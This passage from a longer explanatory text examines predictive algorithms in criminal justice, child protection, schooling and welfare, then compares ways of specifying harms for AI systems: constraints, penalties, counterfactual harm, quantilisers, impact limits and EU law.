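In US courts, judges have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was correct for 61% of the people it identified as likely reoffenders in one Florida county. This figure is better compared with the share of all defendants who reoffend than with a coin toss, which is the comparison Hayes and colleagues make. It is also unclear what the tool measures. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can be accurate about rearrests but inaccurate about crime.

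An estimate of future risk can lengthen the punishment for a past act. One judge, citing a high COMPAS score, gave a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools about twice the sentence the prosecutor had recommended. The judge reduced the sentence after one of COMPAS's creators testified, and said he would probably have given a year and a half without the score.

Predictions can also keep people out of jail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state replaced much of its judges' discretion over pretrial release with an algorithmic assessment in 2017. They caution that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms. But if a court would otherwise jail everyone who can't afford bail, even a mediocre prediction could reduce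 the number of people it detains unnecessarily.

### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score based on the chance that the child will later enter foster care. Coston and colleagues cite a study that defends foster placement as a proxy for harm because children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. The score seems to track danger, but officials decide which children enter foster care, so it may also partly reflect which families they tend to separate.

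That study is about accuracy and doesn't show whether investigations protect children. Some may uncover serious abuse, while others may frighten parents away from services they need. To find out, the county would have to compare what happens to similar children with and without an investigation.

The case for acting early is stronger in child protection than in most policing, since a small child can't leave home or call for help. A high risk score can be a good reason for a caseworker to visit a family, because the visit may produce evidence about that particular family. But removing a child should require such evidence, since the score only summarises what happened to other families with similar records.

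Office rules can let a score override a worker's judgment. In Allegheny, once the score passed a threshold, a call worker couldn't prevent an investigation unless a supervisor intervened. Hayes and colleagues cite this as a procedure that limits the decision-maker's own autonomy. Such a rule could protect a child from a careless worker, but it also overrides a worker who knows why the score is wrong.

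### An early warning system in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race. School counsellors use the predictions mainly to decide which new ninth-graders may need help. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but lets schools decide what help to give.

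Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on over 200,000 pupils and found that it ranked them well by risk. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, but so did 70% of those labelled high-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the label helped. The system turns a continuous score into risk categories at fixed cut-offs, so pupils just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike except for their label. A sudden difference in graduation between them is probably due to the label and how schools responded to it. The higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the system may have helped or had no effect. The researchers suggest that schools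 lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into effective help.

Other trials support that explanation but don't prove it. In a federal trial in 73 schools, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Georgia State University had more success with a data-driven advising programme, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The trial tested data and advice together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

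Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. Pupils at the same school have similar chances of graduating, and once the state knows a pupil's school and district, its data on that pupil adds little to the prediction. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that giving extra help to pupils in such schools would raise graduation rates at least as much as targeting individuals, and would not require detailed data on each child.

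Their argument assumes that the help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That is plausible for smaller classes or better teaching, but less so for help with a specific problem, such as caring for a sick parent. A counsellor would have to find out about that problem, though, because it wouldn't show up in a risk score. The researchers also warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

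### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that problems like these are typical. They use "predictive optimisation" for deciding about individuals by using machine learning to predict their future outcomes. They examined eight applications, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and found the same shortcomings throughout:

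- Accurate predictions don't necessarily lead to good decisions.
- The outcome in the data differs from the one that people care about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people whom the tool will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical adjustments don't remove the causes.
- A fair way to contest decisions costs time and money, which reduces the promised savings.
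- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wisconsin's system shows that accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions, and the use of rearrest in place of crime shows that a tool's target can differ from the outcome of interest. Moving a tool to a new setting can also cause serious errors. Liu and colleagues report that a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases in an outside evaluation, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

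Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that using a tool isn't harmful. Otherwise the people it misjudges have to prove the harm, often without access to the data. This seems right when a prediction is used to detain someone or take a child from its parents, but using one to offer free tutoring needs less justification.

These shortcomings are not enough to decide whether an institution should go back to human judgement, because caseworkers also rely on proxies and treat groups differently. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a tool with what the organisation would do without it, such as applying fixed priority rules or leaving the decision to a judge.

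### Why statistics often beats judgement

Statistical methods usually do well in that comparison. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and predicted success on parole for anyone with at least ten. He compared his predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 cases.

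| Who made the prediction | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points were at least as accurate as either psychiatrist, and they gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such comparisons and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than experts. A later review of 136 comparisons found mechanical methods clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

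Recht explains this result by the way researchers score the predictions. Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and three of them later reoffend. A common measure of error is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.3 for all ten gives an error of 0.21, and any other single prediction for all ten gives a larger error, such as 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. A psychiatrist who sees only the same records can't tell the prisoners apart, so the best prediction is the group's rate. Experts can do better only if they know something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg.

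The comparison is fair only when the question has a few clear answers, a computer can read the data, the future resembles the past, and the average result is what matters. Recht warns that rules go out of date quickly and that professionals who rely on them can lose their skills. He also notes that the person being judged cares more about their own case than about the average.

Within those limits, Meehl's finding is strong evidence for the accuracy of statistical prediction. It doesn't show that detention works or that a parole board may keep someone in prison because of other prisoners' records. Wang and colleagues object that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem doesn't help anyone discover better interventions, and Burgess's table contains no answer to that objection. But Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and thought his points would be fairer than the existing process.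 If a board is going to make predictions anyway, better ones could free people who are safe to release.

### Finding the people who most need help

Welfare agencies often have too few staff to assess everyone who may need support. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask whether an agency should spend more on improving its predictions or on assessing more people. In their model, the agency wants to find the worst-off share β of the population but can assess only a share α. It assesses the people with the worst predicted outcomes, and its success is measured by the share of the worst-off it reaches. The quality of the predictions is measured by R², the fraction of the variation in people's outcomes that they explain.

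Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off fifth and can assess a fifth of the population. The model, which assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, gives these results:

| Policy | Share assessed, α | Quality of prediction, R² | Share of the worst-off reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 0.45 | 54% |
| More assessments | 40% | 0.25 | 69% |

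The extra assessments reach about two and a half times as many additional people as the better model does, so they are the better investment unless they cost more than about two and a half times as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove similar results for small improvements across a wide range of conditions, and find the same pattern in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Better prediction matters most when the existing predictions are almost useless or already nearly perfect.

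All of this assumes that assessing someone who isn't in need does no harm. A job adviser who sees too many people wastes some time. If the police detained 40% of a population instead of 20%, they would catch more of the people who would have caused harm, but this would not be an improvement, because they would also detain more people who would not have.

Waiting for better predictions also has drawbacks. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who learns more about people each year while some of them drop out. The people at highest risk tend to leave first and are often the easiest to identify, so the planner may become worse at ranking those who remain. Later help also has less time to work. Suppose a pupil has a 30% chance of leaving school each year and help would remove that risk completely. Help given with four years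 to go averts a 76% chance of dropping out, compared with 30% when only one year is left. In the model, early help is most valuable when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

### The right to be more than a prediction

Someone can object to a prediction about her even if it is accurate and the intervention works. She might complain that the institution is judging her by what other people did. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) develops this complaint into an ethical principle. Under this principle, an institution violates a person's predictive privacy if it uses data about many others to predict sensitive information about her, correctly or not, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect someone's well-being or freedom.

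One lender took into account whether loan applicants used capital letters in its online form. An applicant agrees to fill in the form but may have no idea what the lender infers from her typing. She can't protect herself by keeping her history private, because the inference comes from the histories of other borrowers. Mühlhoff therefore thinks that privacy needs collective protection and that people who share their data have duties to the people it may affect.

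He also describes a "prediction gap". A model gives the probabilities of several outcomes for people with a certain record, but an institution often picks one outcome and treats the individual as if that outcome were certain. He thinks this violates human dignity. However, an institution can act on a probability without treating it as a certainty, as when a counsellor offers tutoring to a pupil with a 30% risk of dropping out. The gap matters most when the response would be defensible only if the prediction were true.

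The objection to using other people's records can't rule out all such evidence. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar argument in medicine that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn from earlier patients either. A judge who relies on experience also uses what other defendants did. But the judge can hear a defendant explain why his case is different, and an institution that uses a score should give him the same opportunity.

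Another objection to detention is that it takes away the person's chance to act otherwise. People can change their minds until they act, and in the base-rate example 990 of the 1,070 flagged people would never have caused the harm. If detained, they could not prove this, because the proof would be what they did while free. With a more accurate tool, fewer such people would be detained, but those who were would still be unable to prove that the prediction was wrong.

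States sometimes restrict people who have done nothing wrong, for example by quarantining travellers during an epidemic. Quarantine is easier to justify than restricting someone over a predicted crime, because it is short and carries no blame, and a test can often end it. Unlike a crime, an infection also doesn't depend on what the person decides to do.

Milder responses can also affect autonomy if people begin to see themselves as the label describes them. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, said of Wisconsin's system in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". Two Black students wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a “Predicted” Life* (2023) that they had proved the algorithm wrong. Strictly, they hadn't, because a student labeled high risk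 can still have a 70% chance of graduating, but they were right about how people hear the label.

*Beyond “Fairness”* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a history of stigmatising the "dropout". The Wisconsin findings support part of this argument, since they trace much of the risk to schools and districts. A state could use the same data to fund those schools without labelling any child. Where individual scores are necessary, it matters whether they depend on things a pupil can change, such as her attendance, or things she can't, such as her race or her family's income.

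### What the law forbids and what police forces do

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns part of the autonomy objection into law. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned the sale or use of any AI system, however accurate, that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. Examples in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

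The article permits AI systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Detectives could therefore use software to help analyse the evidence against a suspect, but not to make someone a suspect for resembling past offenders.

The word "solely" leaves room for dispute, because a police force could add some evidence about a person's conduct to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, predictions about places generally fall outside the ban, so the feedback problem in the urn model remains. Predictions about school dropout or a person's risk of becoming a victim are also outside it, since neither concerns whether that person will commit a crime.

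The Act doesn't bind British police forces. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 UK forces had used tools to predict where crime would happen and 11 had used tools to predict who would commit it. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice study originally called the "Homicide Prediction Project". The ministry said the study was only research, meant to improve assessments of people on probation. It also said the study used data only on people with at least one conviction, but Statewatch disputed this, citing documents that appeared to cover people who had contacted the police as victims.

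In August 2025 the UK government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a full version by 2030. It would combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. Police will need to correct for where they patrolled before if they use the map to choose where to patrol, and if they also use it to single out people who live in those areas, they will have to justify treating each of them as a suspect.

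## Is it easier to specify harms to prevent than goods to pursue?

Police forces and courts use predictions to stop people from doing harm, and designers can also try to stop the predictive system itself from doing harm. Since nobody can write down everything people value, designers could list what the system must not do to people, let it optimise an ordinary objective within those limits, and leave people to pursue their own good. For example, a feed could still rank posts for engagement as long as it didn't spread threats or steer users towards self-harm. The system still needs an ordinary objective because a feed whose only goal was to minimise harm would do best by showing nothing.

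The idea is much older than computers. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that public policy should put reducing avoidable suffering before increasing happiness. He thought that someone in pain has a claim on our help that a contented person who could be happier doesn't. He also thought people could agree more easily on which evils to fight than on what an ideal society would be like. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering should kill everyone painlessly. His objection doesn't apply if preventing harm is a limit on other goals rather than the only goal.

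The European Commission's expert group on AI made "prevention of harm" one of its four ethical principles in 2019, along with respect for autonomy, fairness and explicability. It acknowledged that these principles could conflict and gave the example of predictive policing, where surveillance that reduces crime can also reduce liberty.

### Do people agree more about harm?

Agreement on general principles doesn't show that harms are easier to specify. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, reviewed the lists of principles that companies, governments and professional bodies had published since 2017. They found wide agreement that AI should not harm people, and equally wide agreement that it should serve the common good. They suspect phrases like "the benefit of humanity" are popular because they commit nobody to much, and "do no harm"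 may be popular for the same reason. The consensus may also be shallow, since the groups read similar papers and built on one another's work. A promise not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to guide action, but many people disagree with it.

Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, had the same difficulty when classifying the harms that forecasts can do. They think almost everyone accepts that machines should avoid harming people, but people disagree about what counts as harm. Their working definition is "unjustly or wrongly setting back an interest" of a person or group. A shop that loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback to its interests, but not a wrongful one, so a system that applied this definition would need an account of what is unjust.

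Offence, lost opportunities and slow cultural change are good tests of how far people agree on what counts as harm. A cartoon mocking a religion may deeply upset a believer. Mill would not have let society ban it for that reason, and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated offence as a separate category from harm. But a Microsoft list of technology harms, which Rostami-Tabar and colleagues use as a starting point, includes emotional distress. A classifier built on that list might remove a cartoon that one built on Mill's principle would leave up.

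Microsoft's list also includes lost opportunities in work and housing. Suppose a feed never shows a woman an advertisement for a job she would have got. She has no pain or injury to report and never finds out about the job. Whether the feed harmed her or only failed to help her depends on whether she had a claim to see the advertisement.

Slow cultural change is harder still, because no single recommendation does noticeable damage. If a feed favours national arguments over local news for ten years, a town may lose its newspaper, and younger residents may not miss it. Limiting the harm each recommendation may do would not prevent this, and it can also fail to prevent more obvious harms. If each recommendation may carry at most a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, a platform that makes a billion recommendations a day could cause 1,000 injuries a day without breaking the rule.

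People probably agree most about threats, fraud and physical injury, but they also agree about many goods, such as health and friendship. Harms may be easier to specify because designers can forbid a harm without deciding how much it matters compared with everything else.

### A limit on harm or a price for it

That advantage depends on how designers include the harm. They can make it a constraint:

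maximise U subject to E[h] ≤ ε

Here U is the ordinary objective, E[h] is the expected harm and ε is the most they will allow. Or they can use a weighted penalty, in which λ is the price of a unit of harm:

maximise U − λE[h]

Suppose a company can choose between three rankings.

| Ranking | Benefit, U | Expected harm | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
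| B | 60 | 4 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With a limit of 4, the company chooses B. No penalty would make it choose B, because A scores highest when λ is below 6, C scores highest when λ is above 6, and the two tie for highest at 6. Under a penalty, a large enough benefit can also outweigh any amount of harm. At λ = 7 the company rejects A, but it would accept a new ranking with a benefit of 200 and a harm of 20, which scores 60, even though that ranking does twice as much harm as A.

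Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien discuss this problem for deep learning in *Position* (2025), since engineers in that field often turn requirements into penalties. If the problem is convex, which roughly requires that each further reduction in harm means giving up at least as much benefit as the last, the right penalty weight λ gives the same answer as the constraint. Deep learning problems are seldom convex, and the right λ is seldom known, so engineers have to search for it by trial and error. In one example, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven full training runs. A constrained method can meet the requirement in one run by raising λ while the network exceeds the limit and lowering it while the network is within the limit.

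They also argue that ε makes a company easier to hold accountable than λ does. A company that raises ε from 4 to 6 has visibly relaxed its rule, and an auditor can check whether it meets either number. A company that lowers λ has also relaxed its rule, but it can describe the change as routine tuning. Facebook did nearly the opposite of limiting harm when Zuckerberg would not accept a fix for harmful reshares if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", because this made engagement the constraint and any reduction in harm had to fit within it.

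Constraints have drawbacks too. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a model may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, and that penalties suit softer preferences. A limit of 4 would also reject a ranking with a harm of 4.1, however much good it did. Constraints best suit harms we would refuse to trade for a better feed.

### Measuring harm against what would have happened

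Both formulas need a number for harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose one based on a common philosophical account, which says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a stated default action:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U is now how well things go for the person affected. The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. The "max" means that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss.

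The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through a reaction. If the reaction strikes regardless of whether a patient would have survived untreated, every 100 patients divide as follows.

| Without treatment, they would have | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
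|---|---|---|
| Recovered (50 people) | 50 survive | 40 survive, 10 die |
| Died (50 people) | 30 survive, 20 die | 40 survive, 10 die |
| Total | 80 survive | 80 survive |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 saves 30 of every 100 patients and harms none. Treatment 2 saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered, so its expected harm is 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a system that compared only survival rates would rank them equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

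However, doctors could not detect this difference by counting survivors in a trial. With either treatment, the 20 people in 100 who die might all have died anyway, or might all have recovered without it, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. To narrow the range, doctors need to know how each treatment works. A platform that tests a new feed has the same problem. Facebook found no average difference in well-being after its 2018 change, but the change could still have made many users better off and just as many worse off.

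Richens and colleagues put the measure into an objective by subtracting λ times the harm from utility. This is a weighted penalty, so enough benefit can still outweigh any harm. Suppose a third treatment cures 90% of patients and kills 10%, half of whom would have recovered without it. Its score is 0.9 − 0.05λ, which is higher than treatment 1's 0.8 if λ is below 2. A constraint capping expected harm at 0.02 would rule the treatment out whatever λ was.

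In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the drug's effect. Harm here means any worsening of symptoms compared with taking no drug. The result is encouraging for the preventive approach because it suggests that most of the harm can come from the last small gain in the objective. It covers only one drug and one model, though, and the researchers didn't test the doses on patients.

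They also prove that no objective that scores only actions and outcomes can reliably avoid harm. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will cause the system to choose needlessly harmful actions, even if its developers retrain it. The theorem requires only mild assumptions about what users want, but it doesn't show how likely such a change is.

A system that is cautious about bad outcomes can still cause harm. In one example, Alice has invested $80, and her assistant can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant designed to avoid variable returns would shrink or cancel her investment rather than make the trade, because it treats the market's fluctuations as effects of its own actions. An assistant that avoids counterfactual harm would never lower her expected return. Similarly, a feed designed to prevent every bad feeling might hide news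 of a flood from people whose homes were at risk.

### Which default should a feed use?

Whether a feed counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. Suppose a woman's evening with a platform's ranked feed is worth 5 to her, on a made-up scale from 0 to 10. The table compares that value with four possible defaults.

| Default | Value of her evening | Harm done by the ranked feed |
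|---|---|---|
| The platform's present ranking | 5 | 0 |
| A newest-first feed | 4 | 0 |
| No app | 7 | 2 |
| A feed that follows her written instructions | 8 | 3 |

If a company measured harm against its present ranking, keeping that ranking would never count as harm. Newest-first order is easier to defend as the default because the company doesn't select the posts, but when Facebook and Instagram tried it, people saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

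Richens and colleagues don't give a general method for choosing the default. In their examples, it often depends on what someone ought to do. A doctor who fails to give a patient the standard treatment harms him, because the default is to treat him, but a bystander with no duty of care doesn't harm him by failing to help. By that reasoning, we need to decide what a platform owes its users before we can measure how much it harms them.

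Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default level, and
- the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome in place of a better one.

If the woman is entitled to an evening worth at least 6, the ranked feed harms her, since she would have had a 7 without the app. If she is entitled to only 4.5, the feed merely fails to benefit her. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects them.

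One objection to defining harm relative to a default action is that the default can hide harm. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a doctor who follows them causes no harm by definition, even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default here should be no treatment, because the question is what the drug did. That answer is sensible, but it means choosing the default to suit the question.

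Both groups must also handle harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose a teenager copies a dangerous stunt from one app and would otherwise have seen it on another app a minute later. By the simple comparison, the first app did no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by holding fixed the fact that the second app didn't show him the stunt. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by ignoring the first app's effect on the second, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues have no principled way of choosing which effects to ignore.

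Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition counts too many cases as harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Under the rival definition, one can hold the second sniper's inaction fixed and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, though the officer could not have saved him. Neither definition matches every intuition, and both require a person to supply the default.

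### Optimising less

Designers who can't list every harm could instead limit how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design for this, which she called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes the problem with a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether this causes a crash.

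A quantiliser begins with a base distribution of actions, such as the things a competent person might do. As *when to use quantilization* explains, it sorts these actions by how well it expects them to score on its objective, and picks at random from the top share q. At q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. This makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was before, so in general

chance of an action ≤ (its chance under the base distribution)/q

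If the objective leaves out some cost, the expected cost is also at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

In the railway junction example, the software wrongly gives a crash the highest value. If human operators set the switches for a crash once in 100,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that uses their behaviour as its base distribution will do so at most once in 10,000. A system that always took the best-scoring action would do so every time. But if all four settings were equally likely in the base distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 would also crash the trains every time.

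Quantilisers usually pass over the best action, so they give up some performance. *explained simply quantilizers* says they trade capability for safety and are only theoretical so far. The protection also weakens the more often a quantiliser acts. If the junction needs 1,000 settings a day, human operators would cause a crash every 100 days on average, and the quantiliser could cause one every ten days.

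The guarantee is only useful for mistakes that are rare in the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that people may forget to include some failures in an objective but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. For a feed, the obvious base distribution is the rankings the platform has used before. If those rankings regularly kept people up too late, the quantiliser's would too.

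Limiting the system's impact is a more direct approach. In the model of a recommender that optimises revenue and engagement quality, the feed began at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the last two numbers are diversity and community well-being. If the designers limit how far each of those two may fall, the system lowers both by the full amount allowed, with the following results.

| Largest fall allowed in diversity and in well-being | Total utility |
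|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 16 |
| No limit | 14.1 |

If the system isn't allowed to reduce diversity or well-being at all, it can't improve anything, because the feed's resources are already in use. A limit of 2 gives the best possible result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". Under certain conditions, some imperfect objective improves on present performance as long as the system's capabilities are limited enough, but the theorem doesn't identify that objective.

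A limit on impact can help with mistakes nobody has thought of. But the designers in the table needed to measure diversity and well-being to enforce their limit, and they had left both out of the objective because they were hard to measure. A limit on all change would avoid this problem, but it would also stop a music service from helping a listener learn to like jazz.

### Preventing harm under European law

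The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a preventive approach to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to carry out a risk assessment of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. In the assessment, platforms must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks.

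Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender. Each platform judges its own risks first, and independent auditors check compliance every year. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act lists kinds of harm but sets no ε for any of them. Because the measures must be "proportionate", a platform can weigh harm against cost, which makes the duty closer to a penalty than to a hard limit.

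The Commission first got a result under these rules in a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the scheme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU. The Commission did not have to prove that the points had made anyone addicted, because the duty to assess risks applied before the launch.

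In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the Act through its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender. It said TikTok hadn't adequately assessed the harm to users' well-being and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding lets a company respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The duties in X's case are much more specific than the duty to reduce risks to well-being, so breaches are probably easier to prove.

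The EU's AI Act also bans some harmful manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they

- materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
- lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and
- cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

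An unintended distortion is enough if the system causes it. Fines have been possible since August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

To apply the ban, a regulator has to establish what people would otherwise have decided. The ban also requires significant harm, although the Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time. Martin, whose news app led him to prefer angry commentary, might have a complaint under several theories of manipulation but none under this article, because he is content and significant harm would be hard to prove. The harm requirement keeps regulators away from ordinary advertising, but it also leaves people unprotected from manipulation that bypasses their judgement without doing provable damage.

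### Someone still has to define the harm

A company that wants to keep harmful posts out of a feed has to train a classifier on examples that people have labeled. The classifier is therefore another specification of values. It can be wrong in the same ways as an objective, including by omitting things that matter. Suppose the recommender must keep diversity at 5 or above but has no minimum for well-being. The system then reduces well-being to zero, just as it would with an incomplete objective. Total utility is 17.2, compared with 14.1 with no minimums and 20 with minimums of 5 on both. An incomplete list of harms can therefore still be useful, as long as people don't treat it as complete.

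Prevention can also remove too much. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts encourage self-harm, and a classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 999 harmless posts along with the 90. Some of the harmless posts may describe how their authors recovered, which could help someone in danger. If the only constraint is on the harmful posts that get through, the company has a strong incentive to remove more. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by including freedom of expression among the rights platforms must consider, so they must also assess the risk of removing too much. But the company then has to weigh one harm against another, which the preventive approach was supposed to avoid.

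The same applies when an institution restricts people because of a forecast. In the earlier example, the 990 people whom the police detained by mistake were all worse off than if they had been left alone. A limit on harm should count the harm done to them as well as the harm prevented.

Mill would have objected to some of these rules for a different reason. His principle covers harm to others, whereas Article 34 also covers harm to the users themselves. An adult who chooses to watch videos until 1 a.m., knowing she will be tired the next day, could reasonably call an app paternalistic for locking her out. Protecting children is easier to justify, and Mill exempted them from his principle.

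A platform could turn autoplay off by default for adults and let them turn it back on permanently. This would help people who would rather be asleep without overruling those who want to keep watching. A default that users can change would be a poor way to handle threats or fraud, because the person who changes the setting would not be the one who gets hurt.
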